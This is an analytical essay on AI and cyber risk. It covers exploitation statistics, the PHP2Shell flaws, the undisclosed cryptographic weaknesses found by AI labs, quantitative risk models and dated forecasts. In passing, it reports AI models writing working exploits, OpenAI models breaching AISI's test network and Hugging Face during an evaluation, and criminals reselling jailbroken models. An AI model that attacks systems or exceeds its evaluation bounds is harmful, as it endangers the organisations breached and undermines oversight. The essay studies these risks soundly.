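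The simplest remedy is to track every flaw for the same length of time after publication. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. As a share of Epoch AI's totals for all CVEs, this early exploitation fell from about 0.8% of flaws published in the first half of 2025 to 0.6% a year later, but it did not collapse towards zero. The counts still depend on investigators noticing attacks promptly, and late reports may add a few more cases among the newest flaws.

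Exploitation may well have become faster over the past decade, since Mandiant's average time to exploit was falling long before the surge. But the most dramatic figures mix a real change with the effect of incomplete data, which makes them unsuitable for forecasts such as the Clock's prediction of an average of one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute.

### Danger or a head start

The surge could be dangerous because publishing a flaw, or a patch for it, shows attackers where to look, and AI makes this information easier to use. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently patched flaws in Windows into eight working exploits, each in six hours or less and for about $2,000. Skilled people used to need weeks. Many organisations take far longer than six hours to install patches. Tenable, a security company that contributed data to Verizon's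 report, found that organisations were taking longer to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using.

Attackers can also exploit unpublished flaws, so finding one first gives defenders a chance to fix it. How much this helps depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. Suppose a product has 1,000 usable flaws and its maker fixes 100. An attacker who would have found ten at random loses one, on average. But if the attacker uses an AI model similar to the maker's, they will probably find many of the same flaws. If half of the attacker's ten are among the 100 fixed, the attacker loses five.

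Garrity sides with the defenders for now and calls AI's impact "real but modest". The evidence so far supports him. Disclosures rose several times faster than exploitation, the number of flaws exploited within a month stayed about the same, and attackers did not exploit noticeably more of the Glasswing firms' flaws. Much of the extra work went into software whose makers had early access to the best models and enough staff to act on the results. Smaller open-source projects are more exposed because thousands of flaws reported in them remain unfixed.

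This balance could change as attackers gain access to models as good as those the defenders used. VulnCheck's data end in June, when issuers published fewer than half as many CVEs as in November. At the rate seen in the first half of the year, attackers would exploit nearly 100 of November's 17,223 CVEs within 31 days, compared with about 33 in a typical month of that half-year. A figure closer to 33 would suggest that the supply of known flaws does not limit attackers.

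## Two warnings of late 2026: the PHP flaws and the cryptography announcement

Exploitation totals cover thousands of flaws, so they are little help in judging whether one especially bad flaw could cause a crisis. Two warnings in late 2026 raised that possibility. In October, governments and companies took websites offline because of two flaws in the programming language PHP. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

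### PHP2Shell, day by day

*A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) describes two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker take over a web server. A researcher working with an OpenAI model found the flaws, which had been in the language since at least 2012. Ward, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, reports that PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known.

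The flaws became public on 20 October, a day before PHP's developers released the fixes. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), written at the time, reports rumours that working exploits had leaked.

Many organisations shut down their sites as a precaution. Finland took government websites offline, and so did the Dutch parliament. Japanese banks went offline too, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The NSA and Britain's NCSC urged organisations to disconnect any system they couldn't fix at once. The SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, which watches for attacks, raised its threat level. It had last done so in December 2021 and has recorded only ten such rises since 2010.

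Ward reports that the security company Qualys counted 167 million PHP installations on its customers' systems, and that about one in a thousand had the update twelve hours after the flaws were disclosed.

Qualys counted only its own customers' systems, so the worldwide total must be higher. But an installation is not the same as a website, and outsiders can't reach every machine with PHP installed. If the twelve hours began when the flaws became public on 20 October, some or all of that time passed before there was a fix to install. The low share of updates would then be weak evidence of how quickly administrators respond.

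### Attempts, break-ins and mass exploitation

Ward writes that attacks were already under way when the fixes came out. Constantin reported on 22 October that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet. Both reports from that week can be right, though they seem to conflict, because most attempts fail.

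Amazon found the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws in MadPot, its network of decoy servers, dated 17 October, three days before the flaws became public and four days before the fixes. Whoever made the attempt may have learned of the flaws through a leak or found them independently. Because the target was a decoy, the attempt is not evidence that any real website was compromised. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

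SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. One research group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, with the busiest hour so far that morning. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had set up to be easier to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an exploit that worked against ordinary servers, but had not published it. There was no known public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

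Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in the article, distinguished between many attempts, an exploit that works on a specific server, and mass exploitation across many kinds of server. By 26 October the first two had happened, but not the third.

Even single break-ins were hard to confirm. On 23 October Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later it withdrew the claim because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through these flaws.

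The statement that no attack had succeeded soon went out of date. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) and breaching a network linked to the US government. Unit 42's retraction is a reason to be cautious about such reports, but this one makes it likely that some real attacks succeeded.

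Twenty-four firewalls are far from mass exploitation. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". That would hardly have been an open question if criminals had taken over a large share of the world's websites. Attackers started before the fixes and probably succeeded against a few real targets, but the feared wave of break-ins was not visible six weeks later.

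### False alarm or averted disaster

Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, thinks the danger was overstated. On 27 October, he wrote in *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026) that the predicted apocalypse had not happened, and that precautions were not the only reason. Many websites have been "left to rot", with nobody installing updates. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, those sites should have been hacked.

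Hunt was responding to what people often call the prevention paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. The paradox is real, but it can also protect a bad warning from criticism. No outcome could count against the warning if disaster would prove it right and calm would prove that people had heeded it.

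A count of break-ins can't settle the matter by itself. Suppose 100,000 websites have a flaw and attackers try all of them:

| | False alarm | Averted disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sites still unpatched | 20,000 | 200 |
| Share of unpatched sites that attackers break into | 0.2% | 20% |
| Actual break-ins | 40 | 40 |
| Break-ins if nobody had patched | 200 | 20,000 |

The number of break-ins is the same in both cases, but the success rate against unpatched sites differs a hundredfold. Hunt was in effect using neglected websites as a comparison group, which is the right approach. He also had support from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which had found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

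But neglected sites may have benefited from other people's precautions. A company that filters web traffic can block an attack on a site even if the site's owner has done nothing. Trail of Bits also kept private an exploit that criminals could have used against the sites Hunt had in mind. His argument works well against the claim that website owners averted a disaster by patching, but it gives less support to the claim that all the precautions together made no difference.

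An owner who hasn't installed an update for years may also fail to notice an intruder, especially one who changes nothing visible. Hunt's comparison is therefore better evidence against a wave of wrecked websites than against unnoticed theft.

A week was also too short to rule out later attacks. In March 2017 the makers of Struts, a tool for building websites, fixed a serious flaw. Ward recalls that two months later attackers used the flaw against Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had not installed the fix, and stole data on 147 million Americans. In VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, about 60% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month.

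Better data could help distinguish a false alarm from an averted disaster. Investigators could inspect a random sample of unpatched servers that outsiders can reach for signs of a break-in. If they inspected 3,000 and found no break-ins, the true rate would very probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 compromised servers in a million. Repeating the inspection after six months would show whether attackers had needed more time.

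Decoys could help if they were set up like typical servers. The 35 successes recorded by 26 October show that the flaws were usable, but the decoys' setup favoured attackers, so the count can't be used to estimate how often an attack would work elsewhere. Companies that blocked attempts could also study whether those attempts would have succeeded, to measure how much filtering protected neglected sites.

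For now, Hunt's explanation seems to fit the first week better. A great many systems were unpatched and attackers were trying hard, yet few attacks are known to have worked. The simplest explanation is that most attackers lacked a reliable exploit.

### When a warning is worth issuing

Ward was more concerned with whether people heard the warning than with whether the disaster came. He said that reporting a breach but not the patch that could have prevented it is like reporting a hurricane's destruction but never its forecast. In the eight days after PHP2Shell became public, CNN, Fox News, NPR and USA Today published 5,610 stories, of which only nine mentioned PHP2Shell or the week's other major flaws.

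That is 1.6 stories per 1,000, whereas the national outlets Ward studied ran a median of 16 per 1,000 on the Equifax breach. Irei writes that warnings "flooded headlines". Both may be right, since Ward's count covers four American outlets and leaves out the specialist press.

A cyber warning, like a storm watch, can be worth issuing even if no attack follows. Suppose that going offline for a day costs a company $10,000 and prevents a break-in that would cost $500,000. Going offline is then worth it if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. At a 4% chance, the company would go offline unnecessarily 24 times out of 25, but on average it would still save twice as much as it spent.

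Hunt and Ward are therefore not as far apart as they seem. Officials can be right to warn about a danger that turns out to be small, because they have to decide before they know how hard a flaw is to exploit. On 21 October they knew that the software was nearly everywhere, that a successful attacker could take over a server, and that exploits might have leaked. Their advice to patch immediately was sensible, but their advice to disconnect whatever couldn't be patched is harder to judge. Disconnecting some systems, such as a hospital's patient records, could do more harm than a small risk of intrusion.

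Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Ward reports that a record 5,461 vulnerabilities came out in the week of 12 October. If agencies had recommended emergency shutdowns for 1% of them, organisations would have faced 55 recommendations that week. The Storm Center rarely uses its higher threat level, which helps keep that signal meaningful.

PHP2Shell shows that reliable exploitation can remain a bottleneck after a severe flaw is discovered, so when assessing AI risk, the discovery of such a flaw isn't enough to infer a severe outcome. This is only one case, though, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

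### The cryptography announcement

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that should take an attacker impossibly long to solve. Future quantum computers could solve some of these problems much faster, so governments have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. NIST, a US agency, sets the American standards for it.

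The warnings about cryptography came within a week and were easy to confuse. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The later warnings concerned separate, unpublished findings.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said that recent discoveries by AI companies, combined with existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other US agencies the same day, the NSA said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm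 as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still upgrade quickly.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

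On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

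According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the US government coordinated their messages that day to calm people. Bitcoin had fallen sharply during the week, and shares in cybersecurity companies had risen. Those price movements are poor evidence about the weaknesses because most investors were relying on the same vague statements as everyone else.

"No immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" can both be sensible, because adversaries, the NSA warned, are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose an agency needs four years to upgrade and its messages have to stay secret for ten. A message sent just before the upgrade is finished must stay secret until 14 years from now. If an attack is likely to become practical in eight years, the agency already has a problem, even though nobody can read its messages today.

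### Judging a warning without its evidence

Anyone could install the PHP fixes, set up decoys and share their findings, so people understood PHP2Shell much better within days. Outsiders can't do anything similar for the cryptographic weaknesses. A lack of reported attacks wouldn't be very reassuring either, because someone who decrypts intercepted messages may leave no trace on the victim's computers.

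The public can still look at who has checked the findings. Two rival companies made discoveries separately, which is better than relying on one, but they didn't specify in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. The discoveries support each other only if they did; otherwise, each still needs its own confirmation.

The NCSC's confirmation is probably the most useful public evidence, because Whitehouse directly described the discovery as valid. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, but Martin's account doesn't explain how the agency checked it. A fresh analysis by British mathematicians would be much stronger evidence than a review of the American conclusion.

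Some of the other support is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's guidance, but they could support faster upgrades without having checked the discovery. The British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The US agencies reached their own view in consultation with the companies that had reported the weaknesses.

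Independent checks of a finding should raise confidence in it more than repeated reports of a single check. Suppose someone thinks a finding has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a careful check would accept 95% of sound findings and 10% of mistaken ones. One successful check raises that probability to 90%, and a second independent one raises it to 99%. If five more agencies repeat the first check's result without doing their own checks, the probability should stay at 90%.

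Silence from other experts is also hard to interpret. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so they could not easily object even if they thought the warning was exaggerated. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that it seems to have been discussing Anthropic's published research, not the private discoveries.

The companies' own upgrade schedules also suggest that they don't consider the discovery trivial. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved the planned upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down, as Soghoian warns, so they would have little reason to hurry otherwise.

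The commitment is still only a promise, and outsiders will be able to check only partly whether the companies keep it. The companies also had to upgrade their cryptography eventually because of quantum computers, so they have only promised to do it sooner. AI companies may also benefit from showing that their models can make important discoveries. The commitment is therefore evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously, but we can infer little from it about how soon anyone could exploit them.

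The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for upgrading the highest-priority systems, three and a half years after the companies' target. It may think that is early enough, and Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. AI companies are also unusually attractive targets with unusually large resources, which may help explain their earlier date. But an agency that expected attacks within months would probably have changed its deadline. NIST, however, has promised a faster timetable for retiring older cryptography.

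A warning is also more informative when it rules something out. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the new standards don't share these weaknesses, which gives people a safe alternative and gives critics a claim they can test. Whitehouse's expectation that criminals won't be able to exploit the discovery is also testable, at least if it refers to the next few years.

The US agencies ruled out less, because their phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets. The NSA's "significant threat", like the Five Eyes warning in June, is too vague to score as a forecast. Johnson (2026) reasonably concluded in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the companies' statement strongly suggests no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent, but that conclusion still depends on trusting people who have seen the evidence.

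The weaknesses are probably real and important enough to justify faster upgrades, but the case that they create an immediate crisis is weak. Every official body that has publicly described the discovery has denied an immediate widespread threat, and no public evidence contradicts them. Governments might hide an imminent danger to prevent panic, but that would leave their own banks and companies exposed.

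### A break without a build-up

Mathematical discoveries can change the risk much more suddenly than ordinary improvements in hacking. Suppose the best known way to break a code takes 10³⁰ steps, and an attacker's computers can perform 10¹⁵ steps a second. Breaking the code would take about 32 million years. A new method that needs only 10¹⁸ steps would take about 17 minutes on the same computers. These numbers are invented and don't describe the weaknesses found in 2026.

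Attacks would not rise before such a discovery. The number of successful attacks using the new method would have stayed at zero for decades, up to the day before, so a forecaster who watched only attack totals would predict no change.

A weakness can be valid and worth acting on without being an immediate threat. For example, a method that needed 10²⁴ steps would take 32 years. Cryptographers would have to deal with it as a serious weakness, since better methods or faster computers might later make it practical, but it would not yet endanger anyone's bank account.

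AI's progress in mathematics was a better early sign than attacks were. The US agencies noted that the latest AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and warned that this ability had implications for cryptography. The ability made it more likely that AI would find a weakness in a cryptographic system, but no one could have used it to predict which system or when.

Two companies made such discoveries within months, which also suggests that others with similar models could. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Keeping their methods secret may gain some time, but nobody outside the companies knows how much, partly because the discovery dates are also secret.

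That time matters more for cryptography than it did for PHP. PHP's developers released fixes the day after the flaws became public, and an administrator could install them in an afternoon, but replacing cryptography across a large organisation can take years. If someone leaked a practical attack, or another laboratory found one, many organisations would have no quick fix. They might also be unable to disconnect the affected systems, which could include nearly everything they run.

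## Forecasts of AI cyber risk: models and dated predictions

Most warnings about AI and hacking, including the ones about cryptography, come without probabilities. But some researchers have tried to calculate the risk, and agencies and security companies have put dates on their predictions.

### A model of nine attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), a project led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI, contains the most detailed calculation. It covers nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to espionage by a leading government. For each, it calculates the yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the loss per success.

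They split the chance of success into steps, based on the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue. They left out tactics whose failure would not stop the attack and treated the rest as pass or fail. An attacker has to pass every step, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

where P(step 2 | step 1) is the chance of passing step 2 for an attacker who has already passed step 1.

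The baseline estimates came from past cases and published data, and one expert checked each scenario. For the version with AI, estimators looked at tasks from two hacking tests: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They judged how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all easier ones.

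"Current" AI meant AI with the best scores in autumn 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturating" AI could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. Estimators gave ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer drew thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

### Efficacy uplift

The researchers define efficacy uplift as

expected chance of success with AI ÷ expected chance of success without it.

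Take an invented attack with four steps, whose chances are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplied together, they give an 8% chance of success.

| Change due to AI | Chance of success | Efficacy uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1 |
| First step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 9% | 1.125 |
| First step always succeeds | 10% | 1.25 |
| Third step rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 12% | 1.5 |
| Third step always succeeds | 20% | 2.5 |

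Even perfect help with the first step benefits attackers less than moderate help with the third, because they already completed the first step most of the time.

In the real model, current AI raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were data theft with purchased passwords and espionage by the most capable governments. Saturating AI gave more uplift than current AI in every scenario except espionage, where the two were about the same. Current AI also raised total risk in seven scenarios, all except espionage and ransomware against large companies. Total risk rose most for amateur phishing. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios.

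The espionage result is probably not a real finding. Part of it comes from the estimators' view that current tools would slow down or mislead expert hackers. The rest comes from how the model averages uncertain quantities, such as the number of attacks:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

The researchers noticed that their estimators often gave narrower ranges for the version with AI, which lowered the calculated risk. For example, if the baseline is most likely 10 attacks a year but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely number to 15 but gives a range of only 8 to 25, the average is 15.5. The calculated number of attacks falls by a third, although the best guess rose by half. A month before the study, Anthropic had reported a state espionage campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work.

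### Who supplied the numbers

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently not noticed. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. One human expert checked all the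 simulated estimates for implausible values, which would catch wild errors but not consistent underestimates.

The link between test scores and real attacks is even weaker. No data show how much solving a given Cybench task improves an attacker's chance of succeeding at a given step, so the estimators had to use their judgement. Phishing had the largest uplift from current AI, but neither test measures the ability to deceive people, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked a suitable test.

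The "current" results are also a year old. Models have improved so much since then that the saturating results are probably closer to what an attacker with unrestricted access to the best models could do now. Most attackers don't have that access. The BOSSAI attacker in Taiwan, for example, had to use weaker models because commercial ones refused to carry out attacks.

### Linked steps and fixed defences

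Multiplying the average success rates of the steps as if they were independent would give the wrong answer, because a badly defended company is likely to fail at all of them. For example, if an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of two steps against the weak half of targets and a 10% chance against the strong half, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying gives a 25% success rate. The true rate is 41%, because 81% of attacks succeed against weak targets and 1% against strong ones.

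The model avoids this error in principle, because it uses the probability of each step given success in the one before. In this example, the correct probability for the second step is 82%, because most attackers who get that far have found a weak target. But people find conditional probabilities hard to estimate, and the researchers asked for a single figure even when an attack uses the same tactic several times.

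The researchers assume that defenders stay the same while attackers get AI, arguing that attackers probably adopt it faster. That assumption looks less reliable after Project Glasswing, which gave the makers of important software the strongest AI model first. In the invented attack, AI raised the chance of success at the third step to 0.6. If better defences also cut the chance at the second step from 0.5 to 0.3, the attack would succeed 7.2% of the time, less often than before anyone had AI.

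### When a model can produce a jump

When a model multiplies probabilities to estimate risk, its estimates usually change gradually as AI improves. They also have an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, an attack that already succeeds 8% of the time can become at most 12.5 times as likely to succeed.

An almost impossible step changes this. If the third step in the invented attack had a 0.004 chance of success instead of 0.4, only 0.08% of attempts would succeed. AI that raised that chance to 0.4 would make the whole attack 100 times as likely to succeed. The simulated experts described such bottlenecks in attacks on large infrastructure.

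The model relates risk to test scores, not dates, so it can predict a sudden jump only if someone supplies a forecast of when AI's abilities, or attackers' access to them, will jump. It also can't calculate uplift for a new kind of attack, because that would mean dividing by a baseline of zero. The researchers say their results are not a forecast.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), present a second model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves. Halstead and Righetti argue that the bottleneck to creating a worm that destroys data on a huge scale is developing an exceptionally powerful exploit, which is much harder than anything else needed.

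Harm has jumped before, without any help from AI, soon after the bottleneck disappeared. In April 2017 a group leaked exploits of this kind that the NSA had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

In surveys run between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) considered what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits in three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. The historical baseline is also uncertain, because only two worms since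 2009 have each caused at least $1 billion of damage. That is a rate of about 13% a year, but two events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 2% to over 40%.

The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti write that the dates "now appear conservative". They don't think the threshold has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they could not rule out that such a version would meet it.

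GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion of damage, which would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The paper found no single narrow technical obstacle to such an attack, so one new AI skill is less likely to make it suddenly feasible than if there were one.

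### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability and an agreed way to decide whether the event happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption...* (2025) had all four. The question opened in December 2025 and covered attacks on critical infrastructure in 19 large countries before 1 July 2026. It specified which sectors counted, who could attribute the attack to a state, and what counted as disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. Attacks that only stole secrets did not count. The final crowd forecast, from 67 forecasters, was 4%, and the event did not happen.

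A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The crowd gave the attack a 4% chance and it didn't happen, so the crowd scored 0.04² = 0.0016. If the attack had happened, the score would have been 0.96², or about 0.92. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

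One good score is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecast of 15% would also have scored well, at 0.0225, and the absence of an attack was only 1.13 times as likely if the true probability was 4% as if it was 15%. Over 20 similar questions, having no attacks would be 11 times as likely at 4% as at 15%. The 4% was also the crowd's last forecast before the deadline, when little time was left for an attack. Governments can take months to attribute an attack, so one in June might have been attributed too late to count.

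Loose wording makes a forecast much harder to score. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal...* (2025), a question on a forecasting website, asked whether such an attack would happen by the end of 2025. Three forecasters put the chance at 19%. AI played a large role in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in September 2025, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, so it is unclear whether the campaign qualifies.

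### Expert forecasts of losses

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked experts to predict the FBI's yearly total of reported losses from online crime. These losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024 (SecurityWeek, *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Neared $21 Billion in 2025*, 2026). The experts made separate predictions for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The third column below shows what losses would be if they kept growing by 26% a year.

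| Year | Median forecast, slow AI progress | 26% growth a year | Median forecast, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $26 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $84 billion | $70 billion |

The institute emphasised that losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But even the rapid-progress forecast, which is about nine months ahead of the recent trend in 2026 and 2028, is about nine months behind it in 2031. The typical expert therefore did not predict a lasting jump in reported losses. Some thought one possible, since the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid.

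The 52% also doesn't measure AI's effect. The two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, although progress in 2029 can't affect losses in 2026. The experts may have reasoned that if progress is rapid by 2030, AI would probably already be more capable in 2026. The FBI's figure for 2026, due next year, will be the first check on the survey, though it will include many frauds that involve no hacking.

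The survey also asked about a broader disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance by the end of 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. These figures imply a roughly 16% or 17% chance of the disaster by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

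The panel in the Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* thought business as usual or a slight increase was most likely, but saw a significant chance of rapid growth. One member gave a median estimate of 350 attacks and cited AI as a reason the number could be much higher. Scoring only the median would ignore this possibility, which is the part of the forecast most relevant to a sudden jump.

### Britain's official forecasts

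In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. On the government scale the NCSC uses, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. The two years are over, but the forecast is hard to score. Serious incidents in Britain more than doubled in the year to August 2025, but nobody knows how many of them AI caused.

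The agency also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have used AI effectively. But attacks can also increase for other reasons, such as a diplomatic crisis, and this test would count those increases as evidence of AI's effect too.

The NCSC's narrower prediction, that more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025, did better. Miessler's ledger contains no attack from 2023 or 2024 in which AI did the work of the attack.

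In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* extended the forecast. The agency judged that the development of fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish was unlikely "to 2027", and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It is unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself.

By December 2026 this prediction looked too cautious. OpenAI's models had broken into AISI's hardened test network without human help and, during an evaluation in July, breached Hugging Face. Whether criminals or governments have carried out such an attack is still disputed. Even if they have, a single occurrence of an event with a 30% chance doesn't show that the agency's judgement was poor. The agency had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

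The agency seems to have understated the risk here, even though agencies responsible for defence have a reason to overstate it. People blame them more for a missed attack than for a false alarm.

### Six months, or eighteen

Security companies have predicted earlier dates. In July 2026, ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* warned customers that they had six months to prepare. It said models comparable to Mythos were "likely" to reach criminal marketplaces within that time, or by January 2027. Elsewhere it said they "could" be on sale by the end of 2026.

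The deadline has not passed. The main difficulty in judging the prediction will be deciding what counts as fulfilling it. ThreatDown found that most criminal AI services were resold mainstream models, jailbroken versions of them, or products that didn't exist. GPT-5.5, which AISI considered comparable to the early version of Mythos Preview, was already available to the public. If a criminal shop sold access to a jailbroken GPT-5.5, the prediction may have been true before ThreatDown published it. There is little public evidence that the prediction has come true if it requires an unrestricted model as good as the stronger version of Mythos Preview.

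The six-month forecast also helps ThreatDown sell its services. The company advises readers to automate patching, pay for round-the-clock monitoring and find unauthorised AI tools on their networks, and it offers services for all three.

In *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, published on 22 May 2026, the security company Flare made two predictions whose deadlines have not yet passed. It expected an open-weight model with Mythos-level abilities within 6 to 18 months (November 2026 to November 2027), and AI that could carry out whole attacks at an acceptable cost within 12 to 18 months (May to November 2027).

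Flare based the second prediction on how long open-weight models take to catch up and how fast the cost of running a model falls. The predicted date depends heavily on what cost criminals would accept, which Flare did not specify. If an attack costs $2,000 today and the cost falls by three quarters each year, it will reach $500 after 12 months and $250 after 18. Halving the acceptable cost therefore delays the date by six months.

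The second prediction may have come true early. By October, according to NorForge, one hacker's agents had broken into more than 100 companies' websites for about $50 each. Most were online shops, and a person still ran the campaign, so Flare's prediction could reasonably be read as referring to something more advanced.

Flare sells monitoring of leaked passwords and criminal forums, and advertises it on the same page as the forecast. But it described the immediate risk as low and advised customers to change how they work instead of buying new tools, which a company that only wanted to frighten people would not do. One of its employees co-authored the SaferAI model, so Flare's forecast and that model are not entirely independent.

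### The alarm over SATAN

Earlier tools also prompted warnings that they would put hacking within everyone's reach. On 5 April 1995, the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN). They had explained in *What SATAN Is* (1995) that it would look for common security problems on a network and report them without exploiting them. It would also teach administrators how to fix the problems, but attackers could read the same list.

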